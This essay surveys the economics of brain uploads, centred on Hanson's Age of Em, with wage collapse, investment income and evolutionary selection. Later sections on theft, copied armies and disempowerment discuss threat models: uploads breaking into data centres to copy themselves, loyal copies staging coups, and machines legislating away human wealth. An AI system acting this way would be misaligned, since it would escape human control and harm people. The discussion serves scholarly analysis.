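where K is capital, such as buildings and machines, and L is the number of workers. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which here is (2/3) × (K/L)^(1/3). Owners of capital receive a third of output.

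If capital stays fixed and the number of workers is multiplied by 1,000, the wage falls by a factor of 1,000^(1/3), or 10. Output rises by a factor of 1,000^(2/3), or 100, and so does the income of capital owners. The dollar figures below are only illustrative.

| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Workers for each original human worker | 1 | 1,000 |
| Output for each original human worker | $90,000 | $9 million |
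| Capital income for each original human worker | $30,000 | $3 million |
| Wage | $60,000 | $6,000 |

If the number of workers doubled every month, this would take about ten months, since ten doublings give a factor of 1,024. Somebody with no savings would go from $60,000 a year to $6,000. Somebody who owned an average share of the capital would go from $90,000 to just over $3 million, if they could keep that capital. Workers would still receive two thirds of all income, but nearly all of them would be uploads, so the original humans' wages would shrink from two thirds of all income to less than a thousandth.

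The tenfold fall in the wage depends heavily on holding capital fixed. If people also built a thousand times as many offices and machines, each worker would have as much equipment as before and the wage would return to $60,000. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, wages don't change in the long run, because capital grows to match the larger workforce.

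The supply of land cannot catch up, but they put the share of income going to natural resources at under 5%. If the share were 5%, and workers and capital both grew a thousandfold, the wage would fall by only 29%, and a 41% rise in productivity would cancel the loss. For land alone to cut the wage to a tenth of its level, workers and capital would both have to grow by a factor of 10^20, or about 66 doublings. The speed of the collapse therefore depends on whether uploads multiply faster than the capital they work with. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks it plausible that AI workers would multiply faster, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job.

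### What *The Age of Em* adds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) expanded the essay into a detailed picture of a society of uploads, which Hanson calls "ems". He assumes that emulation is cheap and, usually, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then applies standard results from economics and other sciences to topics ranging from plumbing to romance.

Hanson expects wages to fall until almost all of them are within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and supporting utilities. He expects this once people have scanned about 1,000 humans who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Most wages would go to the 1,000 or so most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Their members might work 12 hours of each subjective day.

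Hanson points out that most humans before the industrial era, and almost all animals, lived near subsistence. He adds that an upload's poverty need not involve hunger, sickness or pain, and that its virtual surroundings could be luxurious by our standards. Another commenter in the reading group replied that comforts would last only as long as they did not distract anyone from work. Hanson agreed that they must not be too distracting, but thought this left plenty of room for luxury.

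Speed gives uploads another advantage. Hanson assumes that hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, so a mind running at 1,000 times human speed costs about 1,000 times as much. In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) described a firm of 341 people in which every manager supervises four others. The top 21 managers spend much of their time in meetings with one another. One upload running 21 times faster could replace them all and eliminate those meetings. In *The Age of Em*, the typical worker runs at about 1,000 times human speed and so experiences about 1,000 subjective years per calendar year.

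Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", would do most of the work. A spur starts with all the original's skills, does a task that often takes about a subjective hour, and then ends or retires. In the 2012 talk, Hanson describes a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor takes the rest of the day off. He remembers a life of leisure with two hours of work a day, although he and his copies together work 2,000 hours a day.

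Fast minds would also crowd together, because signal delays too short for us to notice would spoil their conversations. People thinking a thousand times faster than we do would need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk normally. Hanson therefore expects a few dense, hot cities, with cooling pipes taking up about half their volume.

Humans would live far from these cities. They could not earn a living from work, and Hanson hopes their investments would support them. As in his 1994 essay, they would be rich but marginal. The whole era might last only a year or two as humans experience time.

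### What has to be true

If governments prevented copying, none of this would happen. In the 2012 talk Hanson said that only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop wages from falling, and in the book he adds that enforcement would require intensive surveillance. As the lawyer example shows, one willing person can fill a profession even if most people are reluctant to be copied, and a law in one country doesn't help much when uploads in another can draft the same contracts.

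The copies also have to be good substitutes for workers. An upload that behaved exactly like a working lawyer would qualify, but the "frozen" brain models that seem likely to come first could not remember a client's instructions. AI developers have already run into a related problem. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research group tested six leading AI models in November 2026 on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its general capability ranking.

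Even perfect copies might not replace humans everywhere. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as work in which customers may want a biological human. They note that people still spend a good deal on horses, which lost most of their work to engines. But these jobs would have to support everyone who had lost their previous job, and economists cannot predict from theory what the wages would be.

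Hanson also supposes that factories could produce new hardware about as quickly as lenders wanted it. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if each needed 10^15 operations per second, and that this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. If a human brain needs 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, as Schons estimates, the same chips could run only 10,000 to 100,000 uploads. At the recent pace, the thousandfold increase in the worked example would take more than eight years, and reaching eight billion uploads would take 14 to 16 years. Faster growth would require the uploads to speed up chip-making, as Hanson expects them to.

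### Bryan Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, reviewed *The Age of Em* on Econlib in June 2016. He thought uploads were very unlikely to arrive within a century, but he mostly criticized Hanson's account of what would follow if they did.

He called the prediction that the world economy would double every month Hanson's "single craziest claim". Hanson gave two arguments for it. The first was that a 3D printer could print about half of its own parts in three days, so even if the other half took ten times as long, it could reproduce itself in five weeks. The second was that the economy doubled about every 1,000 years in the farming era and doubles about every 15 years now, so another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to weeks.

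Caplan replied that real economies have hundreds of bottlenecks, and that something as simple as zoning could prevent such growth. He said he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the growth rate. Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry, and that a city or nation that could dominate the world by removing obstacles would have a strong reason to do so. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan insisted that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He thought one in a million was a generous probability for monthly doubling, even if uploads existed.

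Trammell and Korinek's survey suggests growth far faster than Caplan allows but far slower than Hanson predicts. In a simple growth model, output grows at the rate of technological progress divided by one minus the share of income that goes to things people can build more of. Full automation raises that share from about 33% to 95%, with the rest going to land, so growth becomes roughly 13 times faster. An economy that doubles every 15 years would then double about every 13 months. This calculation leaves out zoning and any research the uploads might do, so it can't settle the argument. But Caplan's limit of a doubled growth rate looks too low if machines can do all the work.

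Caplan also asked why anyone would copy a normal human personality. He argued that employers would surely choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, which would make most of Hanson's details about friendship, politics and culture wrong. At Hanson's request, he checked claims from five random pages and judged the book 80% wrong. Hanson tallied the same verdicts again in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and got 63%. Half of the remaining disagreements came from Caplan's view that uploads would be robot-like. Hanson replied that the most productive people he knew were nothing like that, and that he had found no research suggesting that such workers do best in modern jobs.

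Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about slavery. Caplan expected humans to see uploads as property and to threaten them with pain, as Stalin threatened the scientists who built his atomic bomb. Owners have usually had to be careful with such threats because they couldn't tell a lazy slave from a weak one, but the owner of a thousand copies would know exactly what each could do. Hanson thought terror was useful mainly for routine physical labour. He added, in *Caplan Debate Status*, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. This is not very reassuring, because his 1994 essay suggested that many early uploads might be people whose bodies were already frozen, who could not bargain.

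The history of slavery gives little support to either side. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economic historian Bradley Hansen wrote that some statements in Hanson's summary of the research on slavery "are simply wrong" and that others were open to dispute. In any case, no slave-owner could search the whole population for the most obedient worker and then make a million copies of her.

Whether uploads are enslaved or free makes little difference to human wages, because a free upload paid at subsistence costs an employer about as much as an enslaved one, roughly the price of its hardware. Hanson said in 2012 that most of his predictions hold either way. Caplan did not argue that humans would keep their jobs, but he objected to calling them "marginalized" when they would own most of the world's assets. He wrote that nobody pities General Motors shareholders for not assembling the cars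 themselves.

### If designed AI comes first

*The Age of Em* assumes that when uploads arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability. That now looks unlikely. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of the leading AI models at once, or billions of copies of more efficient ones. Another, from September, finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The first human upload may still be decades away.

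Hanson had already noted that only some of his conclusions depend on uploads. Rapid growth, falling wages and a marginal role for humans follow from any factory-made machine that can do most jobs and runs on software people can copy. Only the more human details, such as uploads who gossip and fall in love, depend on copying brains.

But if designed AI came first, it would probably prevent the population explosion of uploads. Suppose AI systems already draft contracts for a few dollars an hour. An uploaded lawyer whose hardware costs $20,000 an hour could never repay a loan, so no lender would pay for a copy of her. People might still upload themselves to live longer, but copying them would not be profitable until emulation became about as cheap as AI. With fewer copies, selection for minds that accept hard lives would be much weaker.

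Human wages could still fall, a possibility economists have recently studied much more. With partial automation, pay often rises even as workers receive a smaller share of income. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that labour's share starts to shrink at a lower degree of substitutability than wages do. In the paper's baseline case, more AI raises the wage while reducing the share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages, though some sectors could lose. In its model, the best division of income for workers depends only on the amount of capital per worker, which cheap digital workers would change by adding to the labour supply.

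Even large near-term changes may look modest beside those Hanson describes. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower and pay for other work grows faster.

The effect of full automation is harder to predict. Trammell and Korinek conclude that it could raise or lower wages, and they describe one way wages could fall even if neither land nor capital is fixed. Investors can put money into tools for human workers or into robots that work alone. As the robots improve, investors move money from tools to robots, which leaves each human worker less productive. With the one-third exponent from the worked example, robots four times as efficient halve the wage and robots a hundred times as efficient cut it to a tenth, unless technology that helps human workers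 improves quickly enough to compensate.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that once AI can do everything, a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. That might still be a decent wage, because computing power would be valuable. He also argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than they were before AI. If they were, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages.

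As Restrepo says, the argument works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. In the worked example, capital is scarce too. People in the AI-free zone would need offices and machines, which now rent for 100 times what they used to, so moving there would not restore their old wages. Even in Restrepo's model, people in some occupations can lose badly. AI takes over gradually if chips are scarce, but if chips are plentiful and the software arrives last, wages can drop suddenly when AI learns the final task in someone's job. Hanson similarly warned in 1994 that delaying uploads would make the eventual change more abrupt, because the hardware would be cheap by then.

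Barnett expects technological progress to support wages for a while and then run out. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it must eventually stop. After that, limited land and energy would lower wages as the number of AI workers grew. He guesses that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and about two in three within a century.

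Economists often reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning that they give up less to do it than AI does. Barnett accepts this but points out that it guarantees only that trade is worthwhile, not that the wage will buy enough food. In the past, wages could not stay below human subsistence for long, because workers starved and the resulting shortage raised the survivors' pay. AI workers need electricity instead of food. If they cost less to sustain than humans do, they will keep working at wages on which a human would starve.

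## Whether humans could live on their investments

Barnett does not predict that humans would starve if their wages no longer bought enough food, because they could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Hanson's argument relies mainly on dividends. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that once uploads arrived all humans would soon have to retire, but that as a group they would be rich and rapidly getting richer. Their survival would then depend on whether they could keep what they owned and whether it would still buy what they needed.

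### Growing richer on a smaller share

In Hanson's 1994 essay, uploads borrow to pay for their hardware, so part of each upload's wage goes to lenders. If most people owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in the lending firms, some of this money would reach them as dividends. If the repayments were large enough, people would gain more as investors than they lost as workers. Caplan rejects much else in *The Age of Em*, but in *What the Future Holds* he reports near-complete agreement with Hanson that humans would live well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to keep running.

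Humans' share of the world's wealth would still fall if they spent a larger fraction of their wealth than uploads did. Suppose each group starts with half and all wealth earns 5% a year. If humans spend 3% of their wealth each year and uploads reinvest everything, human wealth grows by about 2% a year and upload wealth by 5%.

| | At the start | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human wealth | $100 trillion | $720 trillion |
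| Upload wealth | $100 trillion | $13,200 trillion |
| Human share | 50% | about 5% |

Humans end up seven times richer and own a twentieth of the world. That share depends heavily on the assumption that humans and uploads start with equal wealth. Uploads would more likely begin in debt, with humans owning nearly everything. If humans started with 99%, they would still have about 85% after a century, 23% after two and less than 2% after three.

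In the very fast economy Hanson imagines, how much humans spent would hardly matter, because the whole upload era might last only two years. Poor returns would matter much more. If uploads' investments doubled every four weeks and humans' every five, the human share of wealth would fall from half to under 3% over those two years, although humans would be nearly two million times richer. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, predicts something like this, with humans doing well at first and then losing ground to "wilier" uploads. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed lives through about 19 years in a week. A human investor could avoid competing with it by buying an index fund that owns a slice of every company. But that works only if uploads sell shares in their best ventures to outsiders, and a clan of copies that trust one another might prefer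 to keep the profits.

### People with nothing to invest

In the previous section's example, someone with a hundredth of an average share of the world's capital would get $30,000 a year, which is enough to live on. Someone with no capital would have only the $6,000 wage, which would fall as copying continued.

Hanson writes in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, and might starve without charity or insurance. In an interview with io9, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he said that they "may or may not" get charity from other humans, and that charity from uploads might consist mainly of a chance to become an upload. The first scans would destroy the brain, so people who doubt that an upload would really be them would have to choose between starving and what they regard as dying.

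Hanson's insurance plan splits an ordinary index fund into two claims. One pays out only if automation suddenly takes most jobs before a certain date, for example if the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. The other pays out only if this doesn't happen. Workers buy the first claim, and investors who think such a collapse is unlikely buy the second. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year.

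A $300 policy seems too cheap. A 1% chance of $30,000 is worth $300, but $30,000 replaces only one year's wages. Drawing that much every year from a fund that returns 3% would take $1 million, and a 1% chance of $1 million costs $10,000 a year. The $300 policy would be enough only if investments grew enormously after the event, as Hanson thinks they would.

Many people could not spare even $300. In a 2006 debate, the bioethicist James Hughes asked Hanson to consider the scenario from the position of "the billions who live on dollars a day", and argued for a guaranteed basic income. Hanson replied that he didn't know who would count as poor (Hanson and Hughes, 2007, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*). He argued that uploads might earn $1 a year, so taxing them would take money from the poorest workers on Earth and give it to humans who each need thousands of times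 as much.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022) conclude in a Brookings working paper that if wages fall a lot, only widely spread ownership of capital or public benefits can prevent mass misery. Whether such benefits are paid would depend on who controls taxes, but they would be affordable. In the worked example, output reaches $9 million for each original human worker, so paying each of them $30,000 a year would take a third of one percent of output.

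### Why workers do not rob the retired

Hanson's main reason for thinking uploads would respect human property is that we mostly respect the property of people weaker than ourselves. Workers today could band together, take everything retired people own and stop supporting them. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he says they don't because the robbery would be hard to organise and would set a precedent. Once a majority had robbed the old, it would find robbing the sick or the idle rich easier, and many of the robbers would worry about being next. If the targeted group had friends and business partners throughout society, it would also hear of the plan early and fight back, or suggest a different victim.

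He therefore advises people to live and trade among uploads and use the same courts as they do. *Prefer Law to Values* compares humans in a world of vastly superior machines to someone choosing a country to retire to. A sensible retiree cares more that the country protects her savings than that its citizens share her opinions.

Humans might also have allies among retired uploads. Hanson expects uploads' minds to become inflexible after a subjective century or so of work, and expects them to then retire and run slowly on their savings. A law that let workers seize the wealth of people who no longer work would threaten these retirees as well as humans.

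Katja Grace at first thought Hanson's argument unlikely, and she examines it in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a promise by everyone in a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit a majority without being reported, and each person they approach has good reason to report them. Grace thinks this could work among machines that feel nothing for us, because it doesn't require kindness. Even very weak humans could be safe if there were many powerful agents and none could easily form a majority.

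But Grace's argument also suggests that this protection might fail if society has one obvious dividing line, because people on the stronger side can then expect each other to join an attack without having to plot. The robbery might not even frighten them afterwards, because they could see it as a special case. Grace concludes that separate laws for humans and machines would be a terrible idea, and that a great variety of robots and human-machine mixtures would help by blurring the line. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson similarly recommends making the difference between "them" and "us" less noticeable.

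Few differences would be more noticeable than the one between a biological human and an upload. Hanson forecasts that humans will live far from the hot upload cities, do no useful work and think so slowly that most uploads would find talking to them excruciating. This is close to the segregation he warns against. The comparison with retired people is also weaker than it looks, because today's workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Early uploads would have some ties to humans, through living relatives and memories of having had a body. But if the emulation memo discussed earlier is right that purpose-built AI will outcompete emulations, humans' likelier rivals would lack even these ties.

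### Theft, lobbying and stolen computers

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls Hanson's picture of humans living on dividends too optimistic. According to the essay, such intelligent uploads would find some way to take all the income, and humans would go extinct unless the uploads gave them welfare. The essay doesn't explain how the uploads would take the income.

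Bostrom suggests that powerful newcomers could take property in one big coup or a series of small assaults, or persuade governments to pass laws that unfairly favour them. Humans living on investments would be like the less productive minds he describes, which he expected to lose more than they stole back.

Legislation might be enough to deplete human wealth, even if nobody stole property or refused to honour share certificates. In the first example above, human wealth grew by 2% a year. A 5% annual tax on the wealth of people who don't work would turn this into a 3% annual decline, halving human wealth about every 23 years.

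Bostrom doubts that all the weaker agents would be on one side in an open war. Coalitions would bargain for support, and advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance. Some of the weaker agents could join the winners and be safe from then on. Humans might manage this if they struck a deal early, but it is not obvious what they could offer later.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) focus on computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. An upload that breaks into a data centre can fill it with copies of itself, and those copies can help break into the next one. Human investors would also be at risk, because much of their wealth would be in computers. Like Hanson in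 1994, they think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

### An army copied from one soldier

Grace assumes that conspirators might betray each other. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines a group whose members would not. They are copies of an upload and are willing to be deleted for the good of the group, which he calls a superorganism.

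Such a superorganism would have an economic advantage. Its members could save a worker's state when she is rested and concentrating well, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start again from the saved state. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on short tasks. Uploads who want to go on living would refuse to work this way. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let the superorganism outbid those uploads for the computers they run on.

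The same method produces reliable soldiers. The group's leaders could test one saved copy thoroughly for loyalty, then run it billions of times to staff an army, a police force and a civil service. Replacing every copy after a short shift would leave no time for doubts to develop. There could be as many of these officers as there are other residents. Only the copied officer would have to agree to a coup, which now requires many officers to trust each other.

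Deterrence might fail as well. Shulman considers two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would hold back because each would face a 90% chance of dying, but a superorganism might not, since it could replace its losses by running new copies on captured hardware.

It is uncertain whether anyone would make a suitable original. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He notes that the question was about a person's future self, and that being willing to die for a copy who exists alongside you requires more than accepting that view. But one capable volunteer could be enough, just as one lawyer willing to work for little was enough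 to lower every lawyer's wage.

Shulman adds that the same officers could enforce a liberal constitution as firmly as a tyranny, and that rival superorganisms could police a treaty with joint inspection teams. Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, treats the paper as support for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Even without such a ruler, Hanson's own forecast is that about 1,000 clans would do most upload work. A majority of those clans would be much easier to assemble in secret than a majority of eight billion people.

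### Governments that no longer need their citizens

People could also lose control of the state without a coup. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen as AI gradually takes over the work that makes humans useful to institutions. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, restates the argument that governments look after their citizens partly because they need their labour and taxes. If machines supply the growth and revenue, governments will have less reason to do so.

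The paper compares this future to countries that live on oil revenue, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are on average fairly well off but have little say in how the country is run. The comparison therefore works better as a warning about power than about income. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a world in which humans are likewise numerous and prosperous but permanently without influence. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, and it does not assume that dependence on AI must lead to this loss. Kulveit and colleagues' review of earlier work includes a harsher version, in which automated industries can sustain "a non-human economy" and humanity dies.

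*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI systems operate through corporations, replies that governments could redistribute income to people who lose their jobs, and that humans could still vote and regulate AI. This is a good answer as long as only humans vote. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines robots becoming legal persons and soon outnumbering humans as both consumers and voters. Uploads who remember voting before they were scanned would have an even stronger case for keeping the right to vote.

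This is a problem for Hanson's advice to integrate. If each copy gets a vote, a few months of copying could create a majority able to tax human wealth away legally. He admits in *Prefer Law to Values* that citizens of a democracy might worry about large numbers of immigrants voting to overturn the laws under which those citizens prosper. If uploads get no vote, they become a separate legal class, and he noted in 1994 that slaves and other sharply segregated groups tend to rebel. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise for the same reason, yet a tax on uploads is the most likely source of money for humans who own nothing.

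*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. A society with decaying institutions might struggle to build chip factories and power stations. That could slow the process, but people would also have to live through the decay.

### Priced out of energy and land

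Secure property does little to help people if food prices rise faster than their dividends. Uploads could push up food prices because they need electricity, and producing it can take land that people use to grow crops.

The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so computers as efficient as brains could run 5.7 billion minds on that supply. Today's computers are far less efficient. Schons estimated that one human brain would require 20,000 GPUs. If each GPU used a kilowatt, together they would draw about 20 megawatts, a million times as much as a brain, and 114 gigawatts would run only 5,700 uploads.

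Better computers would not necessarily relieve the pressure, because if minds cost less to run, it would be profitable to run more of them. Suppose a hectare of solar panels averages 100 kilowatts, enough for 5,000 minds at 20 watts each. The same hectare planted with wheat would feed about 20 people. If each upload could pay $100 a year for electricity, the panels would bring in $500,000 a year. To match that, the 20 people would each have to pay $25,000 a year for grain alone. Uploads could therefore outbid much richer people for the land, because it can support so many more uploads.

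Prices would not go that high while uploads could use land that nobody farms. At 5,000 minds per hectare, the Sahara could hold about 4.5 trillion. But an upload population of 5.7 billion would reach that number in fewer than ten doublings, so at Hanson's rate of one doubling a month, it would fill the desert within a year.

Nuclear or fusion power would need much less land, but it would add heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Waste heat equal to 1% of this, or 1,200 terawatts, would warm the planet roughly as much as the greenhouse gases people have added so far. That much power would run about 60 trillion minds as efficient as brains. Far more waste heat would make the Earth too hot for humans, even if they owned it. Data centres need cooling too, so their owners would eventually have a reason to move them into space, but perhaps not soon enough to keep the Earth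 habitable for humans.

Rising rents would enrich existing landowners, so Hanson's 1994 advice to hold real estate as well as mutual funds seems sensible. Tenants with all their savings in software companies might do much worse. Hanson expects uploads to leave most of the Earth to humans at first, but Reason magazine reports that he thinks the economies descended from theirs could fill it within a few decades. Farmers who refused to sell their land could still feed themselves, but people who buy their food would depend on farmers continuing to refuse.

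## Nick Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

Hanson's uploads work hard for little pay, but they are still recognisably people. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom asked whether competition would change uploads further. He described one future in which they hand over their mental functions to outside services until no conscious being remains, and another in which they stay conscious but do nothing except dreary work. Either could happen without war or theft, and while the economy grew.

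Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced better and better forms of life so far and will therefore keep doing so. He thinks the track record is weaker evidence than it looks. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent beings evolved, the inhabitants of the remaining planets would all still look back on a long run of success, just as we do, so we can infer little about the odds from our own history. Even if progress up to now was close to inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last.

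### Handing over a mind piece by piece

In the first scenario, uploads copy themselves while neuroscientists learn which parts of a brain do what. Eventually someone isolates a part that does one job, such as arithmetic, and connects it to another person's upload. Bostrom calls these parts modules. A module that follows a common standard works with more partners and so earns more, which encourages everyone to adopt the standard.

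An uploaded contract lawyer might start by renting an arithmetic module, because it costs less to run than the part of her brain that does sums. She might then rent a language module that drafts better than she does, and finally an executive module that examines her goals and manages her career and savings to suit them. If each function she gives up lowers her running costs by 5%, giving up fourteen cuts them by about half. Bostrom compares uploads who keep all their faculties to people who knit their own cardigans. Keeping them would be a harmless hobby in a rich society, but uploads could not afford it if their wages barely covered the cost of hardware.

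This process may end with no conscious beings left. We don't usually think that a company has experiences beyond those of its employees, and we close companies down without worrying that the companies themselves will suffer. Nor do we think that a surgeon who removes a diseased piece of brain has harmed that piece. A society of modules and vast colonies of modules might contain nothing more likely to be conscious than a company or a piece of brain.

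Bostrom shows that nothing in the process would protect consciousness if it cost money, but he doesn't show that the modules would be unconscious. *Permanence*, a 2004 paper on why we see no signs of aliens, discusses a reason consciousness might become unnecessary. The idea comes from the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder, whose protagonist says that consciousness evolved to deal with unforeseen situations. We don't have to think about walking because we have mastered it, and a species that mastered engineering as thoroughly might run its machines without thinking at all. But an economy that doubled every month would probably produce many unforeseen situations, so on this theory consciousness might stay useful for a long time.

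This would be Bostrom's uninhabited society, in which the catastrophe is the loss of conscious beings, not of biology. He rejects the idea that the winners would deserve the world because they were fitter. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but that would not make the outcome good.

Biological humans would be the least efficient hobbyists, because they could not swap out any part of themselves. They would depend on their property, as in Hanson's forecast, but the retired uploads he hopes would be their allies might no longer exist.

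### Work and nothing else

In the second scenario, uploads remain conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. Bostrom lists things people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, games, dancing, philosophy, food and friendship. Enjoying these things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not help uploads. The most successful upload might be one that works nonstop at a repetitive task, perhaps "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

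If misery made uploaded workers less productive, their owners could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, as Bostrom (2014) points out in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence*. Owners who wanted the highest return would choose whichever mood got the most work done. The upload economy might be close to paradise if that mood is joyful eagerness, but if it is an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes, the workers might be worse off than the poorest people in history.

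In surveys, most people today say they are fairly happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Bostrom doubts that we can infer much about uploads from this. He suggests that cheerfulness may have spread among our ancestors because it signaled good health and good friends. If so, people may be more cheerful than their work requires. He doesn't predict which mood would be most common among uploads.

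In his review of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016) describes how employers might alter uploaded workers. High doses of the antidepressant Paxil already suppress sexual desire, and stimulants already help people concentrate. With an upload, an employer could apply a stimulant only to the brain regions where it helps, without any risk to the body, and restore a backup if something went wrong. An employer could also switch a worker's reward centre on and off, which Alexander considers far more abject than slavery.

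He sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of workers like these and an economy with nobody in it. To illustrate the second, he imagines a battery company that replaces its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with machines and software. Eventually it has no human customers either, and makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other companies of the same kind, though economic growth could look as healthy as ever.

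But Alexander's comparison blurs Bostrom's distinction between conscious workers and mindless ones. A worker who feels intense pleasure while drafting contracts is conscious, and on some moral views a trillion such workers would be a very good outcome. Alexander finds it hard to argue on utilitarian grounds against a world of people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. He objects because he has other values, which he admits are provincial and arbitrary but wants to defend anyway.

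### Why the present is a poor guide

People today spend a lot of time on things that do nothing for their reproductive success, and competition has not stopped them. Bostrom argues that this is because we are out of evolutionary equilibrium. Our desires evolved under older conditions and have not caught up with new ones. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would probably donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, but very few men do. If technology and society stood still for long enough, people would probably evolve a stronger desire for children or an aversion to contraception. Culture might change faster than genes. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women averaged nine children each in a 1953 study.

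Average incomes can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. According to Bostrom, this has happened for two centuries because people don't want as many children as they could have, and because human reproduction is slow. Neither limit would apply to an upload that wanted to copy itself. A government that guaranteed every upload an income and let uploads copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

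In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi (2025) gives another reason why selection may seem weaker now than it will later. Technology changes so quickly that an advantageous custom often becomes obsolete before it spreads everywhere. If technological progress slows, selection will have time to spread such customs.

### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that one upload in a million belongs to a type that copies itself 1% faster per round than the others, perhaps because it has given up leisure. After *n* rounds, the ratio of this type to all the others is

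ratio = 10^(−6) × 1.01^n.

The two types are equal in number when the ratio reaches 1, after n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01), or about 1,390 rounds. At one round a day, this takes 3.8 years. Halfway through, the new type is only one in a thousand, so it would be easy to dismiss. But 15 months after parity, it makes up 99% of the population.

| Copying advantage per round | Rounds from one in a million to parity | At one round a day | At one round every 25 years |
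|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 38 years | 346,000 years |
| 1% | 1,390 | 3.8 years | 35,000 years |
| 10% | 145 | 5 months | 3,600 years |

The last column gives roughly the pace of human generations. Evolutionary biology gives results of a similar size. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) says that a gene with a 3% advantage can spread through a population in 768 generations, but that a new mutation with this advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading at all, since most disappear by bad luck while rare. Luck would hardly matter in the upload example, because one in a million of eight billion uploads is 8,000 individuals.

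One round a day may be far too fast. Once uploads have filled the available hardware, a new copy can start only when an old one stops, so a daily round means replacing the whole population every day. If a round took a month, as in Hanson's economy, a type with a 1% advantage would need about 116 years to grow from 1 in a million to parity. Hanson expects the upload era to last only a year or two, and after two years the type would have reached only about 1.3 in a million.

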